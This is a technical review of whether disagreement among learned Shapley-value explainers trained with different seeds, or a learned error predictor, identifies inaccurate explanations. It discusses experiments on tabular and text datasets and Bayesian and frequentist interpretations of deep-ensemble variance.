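Two published experiments compare disagreement among learned explainers with their error. In the earlier one, the explainers disagreed more about the parts of an image they ranked wrongly. The later one used variance across seeds as the measure of disagreement. Its explainers disagreed more about the inputs they explained badly, but the correlations were moderate, and a simpler score did better on three of the four datasets.

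### CXPlain

In *CXPlain*, Schwab and Karlen (2019) trained explainers to reproduce attributions that take less compute to calculate than Shapley values. They masked one feature at a time and recorded how much the explained model's loss rose. A feature's attribution is the rise from masking it divided by the sum of all the rises.

Each member of the ensemble was trained on a bootstrap sample, a new training set drawn with replacement from the original, so some inputs appeared several times and others were missing. The final attribution of a feature was the median of the members' attributions, and its uncertainty was the width of the interval between their 5th and 95th percentiles, which covers 90% of them.

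The model being explained distinguished handwritten 8s from 3s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, with 99.85% accuracy. The explainers were small neural networks that gave one attribution to each 2 × 2 pixel block, or 196 per image. To find the true ranking of the blocks, Schwab and Karlen masked each one and measured the change in the classifier's log-odds. A block's rank error is the difference between its true rank and its rank in the explanation.

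They then correlated interval width with rank error on 100 new images, using only the top 2.5% of each image by true importance. Even five members gave a significantly higher correlation than random uncertainty values did (p < 0.001), and 100 members gave a significantly higher one than five (p < 0.001). These p-values show that the effect is real but don't measure its size.

This test avoids the built-in correlation between variance and squared error, because the error identity doesn't apply to rank error. The explanation was also the median of the ensemble, not the output of one member. The correlation is therefore better evidence that disagreement reveals errors the members share.

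The test is narrow, though. If the 2.5% refers to blocks, it covers only about five per image. These blocks have the highest true ranks, so a large rank error means the explanation ranked an important block far too low. The explainer made this kind of mistake with "not amazing" in the pizza review. The test provides little evidence about the opposite mistake, giving a large attribution to an unimportant feature.

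It also concerns features within an image, so a user could learn which blocks of an explanation to doubt, but not which of 100 images had the worst explanation. Seed variance is meant to identify images with poor explanations.

### The test of seed variance

Monteiro Paes and colleagues took 4,000 inputs from each of four datasets. For each dataset, they used 2,000 inputs to train the explainers, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing.

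| Dataset | What the explained model predicts | Explained model |
|---|---|---|
| UCI-Adult | Whether a person earns over $50,000 a year, from 12 features | Multilayer perceptron |
| UCI-News | Whether an article gets more than 1,400 shares, from 58 features | Multilayer perceptron |
| Toxigen | Whether a text is toxic | RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT |
| Yelp | Whether a review is positive | BERT |

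The explainers learned from permutation sampling with 12 orderings per input. For the two tabular datasets, the target explanations came from KernelSHAP runs long enough for the values to converge. The targets for the text data came from runs of fixed length and are noisier.

For each test input, the experiment compares the seed variance of 20 explainers with the mean squared error of the amortized explanation. It also tests a second score, which needs only one explainer.

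### Learned uncertainty

Learned uncertainty is the output of a network trained to predict the explainer's error. Once the explainer is ready, one computes its squared distance from the Monte Carlo explanation of each training input. A second network *s* then learns to predict that distance from the input alone:

$$\min_s \sum_{(x,y)} \bigl(\, s(x) - \ell(\mathrm{Amor}(x,y),\, \mathrm{MC}^n(x,y)) \,\bigr)^2$$

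Here ℓ is the mean squared error between the two explanations. The network has one hidden layer, three times as wide as its input. For text, the input is the average of the token embeddings.

Learned uncertainty can detect errors that all the explainers share because it uses Monte Carlo explanations as a stand-in for the target, whereas seed variance contains no information about the target. For example, if every explainer mishandles negation, their explanations will be far from the Monte Carlo explanations on training texts with negation. The second network can learn that pattern even though the explainers agree.

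The stand-in is noisy, however. If the Monte Carlo explanation is right on average and its noise is independent of the explainer, the expected distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\mathrm{Amor}, \mathrm{MC}^n) = \ell(\mathrm{Amor}, \mathrm{Target}) + \text{noise variance}$$

Suppose one input has an explainer error of 0.01 and a noise variance of 0.05, and another has an error of 0.03 and a noise variance of 0.01. The expected distances are 0.06 and 0.04, so a perfect predictor of the distance would rank the two inputs in the wrong order. If the noise variance were the same for all inputs, it would shift every score equally and the ranking would not change.

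The independence assumption is also doubtful here, because the second network learns from the same inputs and labels as the explainer. If the explainer has partly memorized those labels, its errors on them will be smaller than its errors on unseen labels, so the second network will learn from errors that are too small. Fitting the second network on held-out inputs would avoid this.

### The correlations

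The correlations with the measured error are as follows. Their standard deviations are all between 0.02 and 0.04.

| Dataset | Seed variance, Spearman | Learned uncertainty, Spearman | Seed variance, Pearson | Learned uncertainty, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI-Adult | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| UCI-News | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Toxigen | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Yelp | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

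Spearman's correlation compares only the rankings, while Pearson's measures how closely the values follow a straight line. Someone who accepts or flags explanations with a threshold needs a good ranking, so Spearman's is more relevant. Pearson's is lower in every case, most clearly for learned uncertainty on UCI-Adult, where the score ranks inputs fairly well but predicts the size of the error poorly.

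Seed variance has a positive correlation on every dataset, and its results vary less between datasets than those of learned uncertainty. Learned uncertainty does much better on both text datasets and is nearly perfect on Toxigen, but it does badly on UCI-News. Monteiro Paes and colleagues don't explain why, but 2,000 noisy examples may be too few to learn how the error depends on 58 features. Seed variance doesn't require learning this relationship, so it may be safer when training data are scarce, though four datasets are too few to be confident about that.

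The near-perfect result on Toxigen may only reflect differences in the size of the attributions. Suppose the attributions of a text add up to 1 and are spread evenly over its tokens. Each attribution is then 0.1 in a text of 10 tokens and 0.01 in a text of 100. An explainer that always predicted zero would have a mean squared error of 0.01 on the short text and 0.0001 on the long one. A score could therefore rank errors well by tracking the length of the text, or how strongly the classifier responded to it, without detecting any particular mistake. Seed variance could do this because it also depends on the size of the attributions. The experiment doesn't include a simple baseline such as text length, so it can't rule this out.

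### How much of the correlation is arithmetic?

Even if the members' variance *V* and their squared shared error *S* were uncorrelated across inputs, the Pearson correlation between *V* and the members' average error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(S)}}$$

This equals 0.54, the Pearson correlation on Toxigen, if Var(*S*) is 2.4 times Var(*V*), and 0.37, the correlation on UCI-Adult, if the ratio is 6.3. The measured correlations could therefore arise even if disagreement were unrelated to shared error.

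They could also mean the opposite. If seed variance is tiny compared with the error, it adds almost nothing to that error, and a correlation of 0.5 can arise only if shared error is larger where the explainers disagree more. This is plausible for the text datasets, since linear explainers may barely disagree. The average of *V* and the average error would help distinguish the two cases, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues report only the error. They also don't report the correlation between seed variance and the error of the ensemble's average attribution, which would be a more direct test.

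Noise in the text targets also makes the correlations harder to interpret. Unpredictable noise would lower them, so the scores would be better than they look. But if some texts have noisier explanations than others under any sampling method, learned uncertainty could predict that noise as well as the explainer's mistakes. That would raise its correlation without making it any better at finding bad explanations. The tabular targets don't have this problem, and the two scores are closer on them, with learned uncertainty doing better on one dataset and seed variance on the other.

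### What a correlation of 0.5 means in practice

Suppose the score and the error follow a joint normal distribution after suitable rescaling. If their Spearman correlation is 0.5, then for two inputs picked at random, the one with the higher score has the higher error 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Suppose a user has 1,000 explanations and flags the 200 with the highest scores. Flagging at random would catch 40 of the 200 worst explanations. A score with a correlation of 0.5 would catch about 89. The user would accept the other 111, so 14% of the 800 accepted explanations would be among the worst 200, compared with 20% if the user accepted everything. More than half of the flagged explanations would not be among the worst 200.

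The same calculation for each measured correlation gives the share of the worst fifth that a user would catch by flagging a fifth of the inputs:

| | UCI-Adult | UCI-News | Toxigen | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed variance | 45% | 41% | 57% | 48% |
| Learned uncertainty | 57% | 30% | 80% | 63% |
| Random choice | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

These estimates rely on the normal assumption and are not results from the paper. The true shares could be higher or lower, depending on how well the score separates the worst cases from the rest.

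A correlation of 0.5 is therefore useful for deciding which explanations to recompute. Recomputing the fifth with the highest disagreement would fix more than twice as many of the worst explanations as recomputing a random fifth. The correlation is much less useful to someone looking at a single explanation, such as a loan applicant who wants to know why a model rejected their application. Low disagreement makes a bad explanation less likely, but many bad explanations still have low disagreement.

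### Error at each level of coverage

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also plot the average error of the accepted explanations at each level of coverage, and compare both scores with two reference curves. One is an oracle that accepts inputs in order of their true error, lowest first, which is the best any score could do. The other is random selection, which gives roughly the overall average error at every level. Both scores separate more accurate explanations from less accurate ones, and learned uncertainty comes close to the oracle on the two text datasets.

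The paper's preprint gives some numbers for a coverage of 50%. It states upper limits for the error of the accepted half, which imply lower limits for the rejected half:

| | Average error, all inputs | Accepted half, below | Rejected half, above |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI-Adult | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| UCI-News | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Toxigen | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |
| Yelp | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

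On UCI-Adult and Toxigen, the error of the accepted half is nearly 80% below the average. The reduction is 36% on Yelp and 22% on UCI-News. Monteiro Paes and colleagues don't say which of the two scores achieved these figures, so the figures show what the better score can do and may overstate what seed variance achieves.

The benefit of selection depends on how much the errors differ, as well as on how well a score ranks them. If most explanations are about equally bad, even an oracle can't find a half that is much better than the rest. This could explain the Yelp result, which is surprising because learned uncertainty has a higher rank correlation there (0.77) than either score has on UCI-Adult (at most 0.69). Noise in the Yelp target may also limit how low the measured error can go. Users therefore can't tell from a correlation alone how much error a threshold will remove, and it is better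 to plot the whole curve on inputs with known targets.

### Squared error and the ranking of features

Most users read an attribution as a ranking of which features mattered most, but Yang and colleagues found that a low squared error doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. For example, suppose the target attributions for an input are 0.50, 0.02 and 0.01. An explanation of 0.50, 0.01 and 0.02 has a mean squared error of only 0.00007, but it swaps the last two features, so its rank correlation with the target is 0.5. An explanation of 1.00, 0.04 and 0.02 has a much larger mean squared error of 0.08, but it ranks all three features correctly.

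The same mismatch appears in the experiment, where the oracle that accepts explanations in order of squared error doesn't always accept those with the best rankings first. The two orders agree on UCI-Adult and Yelp, where both scores also identify the explanations with poor rankings. The orders agree less well on UCI-News and Toxigen. This matters most for Toxigen, where both scores did best. Low seed variance there is a fairly good sign of low squared error, but a user can't assume that the explanation ranks the words correctly.

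*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that measures based on the size of the attributions can make repeated runs of the same SHAP pipeline look stable even when the runs disagree substantially about the top features. Newer estimators reduce the differences in attribution size between runs, but their rankings can be about as unstable as those from random sampling.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that learned uncertainty is easy to adapt to rank correlation, because the second network can learn to predict it, either alone or mixed with squared error. For an ensemble, the natural counterpart would be the average rank correlation between pairs of members, which they did not test.

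### Later tests

No one appears to have published a repeat of the seed-variance experiment in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, in which Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) ask whether a different uncertainty, that of the explained model's prediction, can identify unstable explanations before they are computed.

In their main experiment, the explained model is a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, and the uncertainty is the variance of the trees' predictions. They add random noise to each input and compare the SHAP rankings before and after using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. An explanation counts as stable if τ is at least 0.7. They then reject the half of the inputs with the highest uncertainty:

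| Dataset | Stable before selection | Stable among the accepted half | Share of stable explanations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine Quality | 64% | 73.5% | 57% |
| Dry Bean | 81% | 99.6% | 61% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 57% |

The paper does not report the first column, which follows from its precision and recall figures. The column shows that the score removes nearly all the unstable explanations on two datasets but only some on Wine Quality. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the weak result to subjective quality ratings in the wine data, which leave the model similarly uncertain about most inputs. The standard deviation of the uncertainty is only half its mean on Wine Quality, compared with about one and a half times the mean on the other two datasets. With a neural network and the attribution method LIME, using the score to reject half the Wine Quality inputs slightly lowered average stability,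 from 0.747 to 0.725.

A similar check would make sense for seed variance. If seed variance hardly differs between inputs, a threshold will still flag the chosen share of them, but which inputs it flags will be close to arbitrary. The check doesn't require target explanations.

Some of the paper's other evidence is less informative than it looks. On photographs of tomato leaves, the correlation between uncertainty and stability is −1.0, but it is computed from averages at seven noise levels. Any quantity that rises steadily with noise would give the same result, even if it couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one at a fixed noise level. The tests on tabular data do compare individual inputs, but they measure stability under noise rather than closeness to a target, and an explanation can be stable and wrong.

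Two other recent papers measure instability without comparing it with error across inputs. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) studies networks that take graphs as input. It reruns the explainer on its own explanation and treats a connection as doubtful if its score changes. Like CXPlain, this method finds doubtful parts of an explanation, but it needs only one explainer.

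*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) retrains a learned attribution method for language models with three seeds and reports how much its benchmark scores vary. Averaged over 12 combinations of task and model, the main score has a mean of 2.03 and a standard deviation of 0.04. On one combination, however, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the seed used for the headline result scored 2.99, compared with a mean of 2.50. The average can therefore be stable even when the seed has a large effect on particular tasks. The same may be true of particular inputs, but the paper compares seeds only on overall scores.

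The explainer in *ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) outputs a probability for each of many possible values of an attribution and uses the mean of that distribution as the final attribution. The distribution's spread could serve as an uncertainty score from a single explainer, replacing the ensemble. It would measure something slightly different from ensemble disagreement, because this explainer receives only the data and the predictions. Different models can make the same predictions in different ways, so the spread should include uncertainty about which model produced them.

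### What remains untested

Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test image classifiers. Covert and colleagues have trained suitable explainers on photographs, and CXPlain's result on digits is somewhat encouraging. But that result comes from small images, bootstrap samples and a comparison within each image, so it doesn't show that seed variance would correctly rank photographs by the quality of their explanations.

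The experiments also left out generative language models; the stated reason was a lack of amortized explainers for them. The two text models tested each produce a single label. A generated answer contains many tokens, each with its own attributions, so a user would first have to decide whether to compute one disagreement score per answer or one per token.

They used only Shapley values as targets. They suggest that the method would work for other attributions such as LIME, but a few very large attribution values could dominate a score based on variance. The test inputs came from the same datasets as the training inputs. In practice, an explainer may be applied to reviews of a new kind of business or applicants from a new region. If the argument about unfamiliar inputs is right, disagreement should be most useful in these cases, but the experiment did not test this.

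## Is seed variance epistemic uncertainty?

It is reasonable to call seed variance epistemic. It can't be aleatoric, because the target explanation is a fixed list of numbers that enough computation would reveal. But seed variance may be only a small part of the epistemic uncertainty, because it leaves out the error that the explainers share and how much they would change with a different training set.

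### What the user doesn't know

The explained model, the input, the output to explain and the values that replace absent features together determine a Shapley value exactly. UCI-Adult has 12 features, so 4,096 runs of the explained model give the exact attribution for any person in the data. A target that averages over many possible replacements takes more runs, but it is still a definite number. A user who has only a fast explanation doesn't know the exact value, but computation can remove all of that ignorance, as it can for someone who doesn't know the thousandth digit of π.

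In ordinary prediction, by contrast, two taxi trips with the same recorded features can take different times, so even a perfect model would make errors. Researchers have to separate this noise from the model's epistemic uncertainty, which they can't check directly. According to *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), there is no "ground truth" epistemic uncertainty, because it isn't a property of the data. For example, it grows when the learner can fit the data more flexibly. An explainer's epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth either, but researchers can measure the explainer's error exactly, without noise, by computing the target explanations.

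The training labels are noisy, since two Monte Carlo explanations of the same review differ. This noise would be aleatoric if the task were to predict the next Monte Carlo explanation. But the user wants the target attributions that these explanations estimate, and more Monte Carlo runs per label would bring the labels closer to them.

More training data doesn't always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Robin Young gives an example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Every training input is of type 0, and its label is a coin flip. The labels of type 1 inputs all equal a hidden bit. No number of type 0 examples reveals the bit, but one type 1 example does. Similarly, an explainer trained on English reviews might explain a Spanish review badly however many more English reviews it gets. Running the explained model on altered copies of the Spanish review would still produce the right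 explanation. High epistemic uncertainty about an input's explanation is therefore a reason to do more computation for that input, but not necessarily to collect more training inputs of the usual kind.

### What seed variance takes from deep ensembles

Monteiro Paes and colleagues based their score on deep ensembles. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) presented these as a non-Bayesian method. For regression, each network in a deep ensemble outputs a prediction and a variance. The predicted variance estimates the noise in the data, and the disagreement between the networks' predictions estimates what the paper calls "model uncertainty". Seed variance measures only disagreement and does not include an estimate of the noise.

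Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested disagreement alone as a baseline. They trained five networks with squared error to predict the release years of songs, and used the networks' variance to draw an interval around each prediction. The intervals should have contained 80% of the true years but contained only 20%. However, songs with similar features come from different years, and disagreement between networks isn't meant to measure that noise. The target explanation has no such noise, so intervals for an explainer might not be as bad. Still, the experiment shows that the size of the disagreement can be a poor guide to the size of the error.

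Seed variance leaves out the variance that a network learns to predict, which may be more useful for explanations than it seems. Jiménez and colleagues point out that this learned variance includes the network's own squared error as well as the noise in the data. They treat the error as contamination because they want to estimate the noise, but the user of an explainer wants to know the error. Learned uncertainty, the other score that Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested, also predicts the sum of error and noise.

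### The Bayesian reading

A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the explainer's possible weights. The training data raise the probability of weights that fit them well, giving the posterior. Epistemic uncertainty about an attribution is how much the attribution varies over the posterior. If the 20 explainers were independent samples from the posterior, the variance of their attributions would estimate this uncertainty directly.

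There is some evidence that training with different seeds produces a wide range of solutions. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained image classifiers from different initial weights and compared their predictions. Networks saved at different points of one training run were fairly similar, while networks from different runs had almost unrelated weights and disagreed on many more images. Fort and colleagues also made new networks by varying the weights around one trained solution, as many approximate Bayesian methods do. These networks stayed close to the original and never reached the solutions produced by other seeds.

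Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, treat a deep ensemble as an approximation to averaging over the posterior. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) explains that this approximation replaces the posterior with a few equally weighted points, each at a local peak.

One objection to treating seed variance as epistemic uncertainty is that ordinary training does not ensure that explainers trained with different seeds resemble a sample from the posterior. Suppose the data allow two solutions, with posterior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, that give a feature attributions of 0 and 1, respectively. The posterior variance is 0.09, but the seed variance is 0.25 if training reaches each solution half the time and zero if it always reaches the first.

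Each trained explainer is a single point in the posterior, so disagreement between seeds also ignores the width of each posterior peak. A linear explainer has only one peak, so that width is all of its uncertainty. With a flat prior, its posterior variance follows the same formula as the variance from refitting with new label noise, so it isn't zero. But fully trained copies with different seeds and the same labels agree exactly.

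He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, note that an ensemble trained with squared error doesn't sample from a posterior, even in the limit of infinite width. Adding a different untrained random function to each member gives the ensemble a Bayesian interpretation in that limit and makes its predictions more cautious. A related method, called anchored ensembling in the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), pulls each member's weights towards a separate random draw from the prior. Either change would be easy to make to an amortized explainer, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe changing only the seed.

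### What else can change the variance

Three results suggest that seed variance depends on arbitrary details of training. If it measured only a lack of knowledge, it would depend on the training data and not on these details.

Seed variance depends partly on the scale of the initial weights. Suppose every training token has the embedding (1, 0). Gradient descent never changes the second weight of a linear explainer, because that weight has no effect on the training loss. For a new token with embedding (0, 1), the explainer's output is the initial value of that weight. If initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the seed variance for this token is 0.01. Doubling the standard deviation raises it to 0.04, even though the training data are the same. Young proves more generally that, for models that fit their training data exactly, the variance is the squared scale of the initial weights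 times the squared length of the part of the input that the training data don't cover.

This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the variance as an amount of uncertainty, but much less of one for anyone who uses it to rank inputs, because the scale multiplies every variance by the same factor.

Whether seed variance measures epistemic uncertainty also depends on the explainer's size. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied networks with a random, fixed hidden layer, in which training adjusts only the output weights. They proved that when these networks have more hidden units than training examples, the average of infinitely many of them equals a single, infinitely wide network. The variance between the networks is then the expected squared difference between one of them and the infinitely wide network,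 so a high variance means that a much wider network would give a different answer. They conclude that the variance generally has neither a Bayesian nor a frequentist interpretation.

Larger ensemble members may also disagree less simply because they average more internally. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) demonstrates this with random forests, each of which averages many decision trees. As the number of trees per forest grows, the forests agree more and the estimated epistemic uncertainty falls towards zero, even though the training data are the same. Two teams could therefore get quite different seed variances from the same Monte Carlo explanations if one used a larger explainer.

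### Four assumptions

Seed variance is a reasonable estimate of the whole epistemic uncertainty only under strong assumptions:

1. The explainer can represent the function from inputs to target explanations, and its training doesn't systematically pull it away from that function.
2. The Monte Carlo labels are right on average.
3. Different seeds reach the range of solutions that the training data allow, in sensible proportions.
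4. A different training sample of the same size would make little difference.

The first two assumptions concern shared error. The other two concern the variance, and there is now some direct evidence on the fourth.

### The frequentist reading

A frequentist asks how much a prediction would change if one repeated the whole process, including collecting the training data. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, use this idea to explain why deep ensembles work well. For classifiers, they measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 bits for an outcome that is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin flip. They measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, which is how much learning the correct weights would reduce the label's entropy on average.

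Mutual information depends on the posterior, which is usually impossible to compute for a neural network. Jain and Bates estimate mutual information with the bootstrap. They prove that, under standard conditions, the ratio of the bootstrap estimate to the true value approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. In their logistic regression example, 100 models fitted to bootstrap samples look almost the same as 100 samples from the true posterior.

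Training a network on a bootstrap sample *D* with seed *s* gives predicted probabilities *p*. The bootstrap estimate splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\mathbb{E}_{D,s}\,p) - \mathbb{E}_D H(\mathbb{E}_s\,p)}_{\text{resampling part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[H(\mathbb{E}_s\,p) - \mathbb{E}_s H(p)\bigr]}_{\text{seed part}}$$

Here *H* is entropy and 𝔼 is an average over the variables in its subscript. For example, suppose we train networks on two bootstrap samples, with two seeds for each. The probabilities they assign to an outcome are 0.9 and 0.5 for the first sample, and 0.7 and 0.3 for the second. The averages for the two samples are 0.7 and 0.5, which are fairly close, so the resampling part is only 0.03 bits. The two networks for each sample differ more, so the seed part is larger, at 0.13 bits.

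A deep ensemble trains only on the original data, so disagreement among its members corresponds to the seed part. Jain and Bates compared the quantities on four classification tasks. For each task, they trained one ensemble on the full data and one on each of several bootstrap samples. They used four bootstrap samples and four members per ensemble for ImageNet, and ten of each for the other tasks. The first and third columns of results compare sizes, using the slope of a line fitted across test inputs. The second column is a correction that Jain and Bates don't make.

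| Task | Training examples | Resampling part relative to seed part | Same, corrected | Deep ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation of deep ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet, photographs | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| ISIC, skin lesions | 900 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| AG News, articles | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

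The correction accounts for the small number of seeds. Averaging over ten seeds still leaves a tenth of the seed variance. This remaining noise differs between bootstrap samples, so it looks like an effect of the data. When the disagreement is small, it adds about 1/10 to the measured ratio with ten seeds and 1/4 with four. Subtracting it somewhat strengthens the case for seeds, especially on ImageNet.

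The seed part is larger on every task, even without the correction. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles succeed because they capture most of the epistemic uncertainty. By these slopes, the deep ensemble's estimate is around 80% of the total on CIFAR-10 but only a little over half on the skin lesions. The skin-lesion task most resembles training a tabular explainer, because it has few examples and a small network on top of fixed features.

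The rank correlations compare two measurements of the effect of the seed, made with the same type of network on very similar data, so high correlations are unsurprising. They don't show how well the deep ensemble ranks inputs by total epistemic uncertainty or by error.

Jain and Bates acknowledge the limits of their theory. The proof concerns large samples, so it may be of little use for small ones. It also assumes that some setting of the weights gives the correct probabilities and that the data could identify those weights, neither of which is realistic for neural networks. For instance, swapping two hidden units changes the weights without changing the function. They also didn't test any explainers. Explainers predict attributions, not class probabilities, so disagreement between them is a variance, and the split would have to use variances too.

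### What the estimate misses

For regression, Jiménez and colleagues found the full variance by drawing many training sets and training networks with several seeds on each. They then compared this variance with the disagreement in an ordinary deep ensemble.

One test used the durations of taxi trips in New York. The data included over a million training trips, enough to make 100 separate sets and train five networks on each. The average variance across all 500 networks was 0.0129 (in squared units of log duration), of which 0.0096 came from the seeds and 0.0033 from the training set. A deep ensemble trained on the same amount of data as one of the sets gave a variance of 0.0083, which is close to the seed part but about a third below the total.

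This agrees fairly well with Jain and Bates. The variance due to the training set is about a third of the variance due to seeds, within their range of 0.21 to 0.55, although the training-set variance here too may include some leftover seed variance. The numbers are similar, but Jain and Bates stress that seeds account for most of the variance, while Jiménez and colleagues stress that seeds don't account for all of it.

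The more important disagreement is about bias, the difference between the average prediction and the truth. Jain and Bates assume a correct model, so their theory largely leaves out bias. Jiménez and colleagues count bias as part of epistemic uncertainty because better knowledge would remove it. For an explainer, bias should count, because the user wants to know how far the explanation is from the target.

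Their other test was an artificial function that oscillates rapidly on the left and is smooth on the right. The networks all smoothed over the oscillations, and because they agreed, the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low where the predictions were systematically wrong. With 100 training points, the deep ensembles had an average bias of 0.147 and a typical disagreement (the square root of the average variance) of about 0.08. With 500 points, the figures were 0.100 and about 0.06.

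The networks could have represented the oscillating function, but limited data and regularization biased them. Regularization keeps a network from fitting noise, and techniques such as early stopping and dropout make networks vary less but increase their bias. An explainer with stronger regularization could therefore have lower seed variance and a larger error.

Jiménez and colleagues also found that bias was largely uncorrelated with the uncertainty estimates, which is evidence against the hope that explainers share more error where they disagree more. But the test inputs came from the same range as the training inputs, so bias and uncertainty could still be correlated for unfamiliar inputs.

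### Would bootstrap samples be better?

Training each member on its own bootstrap sample, as CXPlain does, should in principle make the disagreement between members reflect the training data as well as the seed. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues decided against bootstrapping. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, so each network learns from less data, and the bootstrapped ensembles performed worse in their experiments.

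Jain and Bates reduce this problem by giving every example a random positive weight instead of dropping some. Even so, their individual CIFAR-10 networks were 80% accurate with these weights, compared with 83% on the original data.

It is also unclear how much variance the bootstrap adds. On the taxi data, Jiménez and colleagues found an average variance of 0.0082 for a bootstrap ensemble, almost the same as the 0.0083 from seeds alone and well below 0.0129. Each member trained on a bootstrap sample 60% of the size of the training data, so it is odd that the variance didn't increase, and the paper doesn't explain why.

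The argument is different for linear explainers. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for models with a single best fit, because nothing else would make the trained copies differ. The text explainer has a single best fit if training adjusts only its linear layer, and a bootstrap sample would change that fit. The sample should consist of whole texts, because label errors within a text are related.

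### Checking the assumptions for an explainer

The explainers of Monteiro Paes and colleagues clearly meet only one of the four assumptions. Their labels come from permutation sampling, which is correct on average for any number of orderings. For a small table such as UCI-Adult, one can confirm this by averaging many low-compute explanations for each of a few people and comparing the averages with the exact values.

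The tabular explainers are neural networks and can probably represent the target function well enough, but 2,000 training inputs may be too few to learn it without bias. For text, it is doubtful that the explainers can represent the target function well enough, because there is no particular reason for Shapley values to be linear in BERT's embeddings.

The direct check is to measure the shared error on new inputs. It doesn't require accurate target explanations. Suppose *m*₁ and *m*₂ are two independent Monte Carlo explanations of the same new input, both right on average, and *ā* is the average attribution of the ensemble. Then

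$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar a - m_1)\cdot(\bar a - m_2)\bigr] = \lVert \bar a - t\rVert^2$$

where *t* is the target. The noise in the two explanations is independent, so it cancels in the product. A single product can be far off, or even negative, but the average over a few hundred inputs gives a usable estimate of the average shared error. With 12 orderings per explanation, this takes 2,402 model runs for a 100-token review. If the shared error is much larger than the seed variance, the score covers only a small part of the uncertainty. One can then train a larger explainer, or use more training inputs, to see which of them reduces the shared error.

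Different seeds probably lead the tabular explainers to a range of solutions, as they did for the image classifiers of Fort and colleagues, but nobody has shown that this range is the right one. A simple test is to train more ensembles with a different scale of initial weights and a different number of hidden units. If the same inputs still have the highest variance, the ranking of inputs by variance doesn't depend on these choices, even if the size of the variance does. Different seeds don't lead a linear explainer with fixed labels to a range of solutions, so training it for longer should make the remaining disagreement shrink towards zero.

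The fourth assumption is also doubtful with 2,000 training inputs, but it is unusually easy to check. Anyone with the explained model and some unlabeled inputs can generate as many new training sets as their compute allows, whereas in most fields each new set requires new measurements. On UCI-Adult, 12 orderings take 145 model runs per person, so a new set of 2,000 explanations takes 290,000 runs of a small network. For Yelp, a new set would take about 2.4 million runs of BERT.

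With ten training sets and five seeds for each, one can split the variance as Jiménez and colleagues did. The seed accounts for the variance within each set, and the data account for the variance between the set averages, after subtracting a fifth of the seed variance. Redrawing the labels for the same inputs would show how much of the data part comes from Monte Carlo noise. One can then rank the inputs by seed variance and by total variance. If the two rankings are similar, an ensemble that varies only the seed is good enough for choosing which explanations to recompute, as far as variance is concerned.

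## When do explainers agree and still get it wrong, or disagree without being wrong?

Explainers trained with different seeds agree on a wrong answer when their errors share a cause that a new seed doesn't change. They may all learn from biased labels, have too simple a design, lack the same kind of training input, or copy a target that describes the model incorrectly. High disagreement about a sound explanation is harder to produce, because the variance across seeds is a lower bound on the explainers' average squared error. It occurs mainly when squared distance from a single target is the wrong way to judge the explanation.

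### Biased labels

The training labels can be wrong through noise, which cancels in an average, or through bias, which is the gap between the average label and the target. Covert and colleagues prove a bound that separates the effects of the two. Let *L̃* be the explainer's average squared distance from its noisy labels and *L* its average squared distance from the targets. If *N* is the variance of the labels and *B* their squared bias, then

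$$\left(\sqrt{\tilde L - N} - \sqrt{B}\right)^2 \;\le\; L \;\le\; \left(\sqrt{\tilde L - N} + \sqrt{B}\right)^2$$

For a single input, the bound follows from the triangle inequality. The explanation, the average label and the target are the corners of a triangle. The squared distance between the explanation and the average label is the loss minus the noise, and the squared distance between the average label and the target is *B*. The distance between the explanation and the target is therefore at most the sum of the other two distances and at least their difference. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality extends this to averages over inputs.

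Suppose the loss on noisy labels is 0.06, and noise contributes 0.05 of it. If the labels are unbiased, the true loss is exactly 0.01. If the squared bias is 0.04, the true loss could be anything from 0.01 to 0.09. In the biased case, the true loss approaches 0.04 as training brings the noisy loss down to 0.05.

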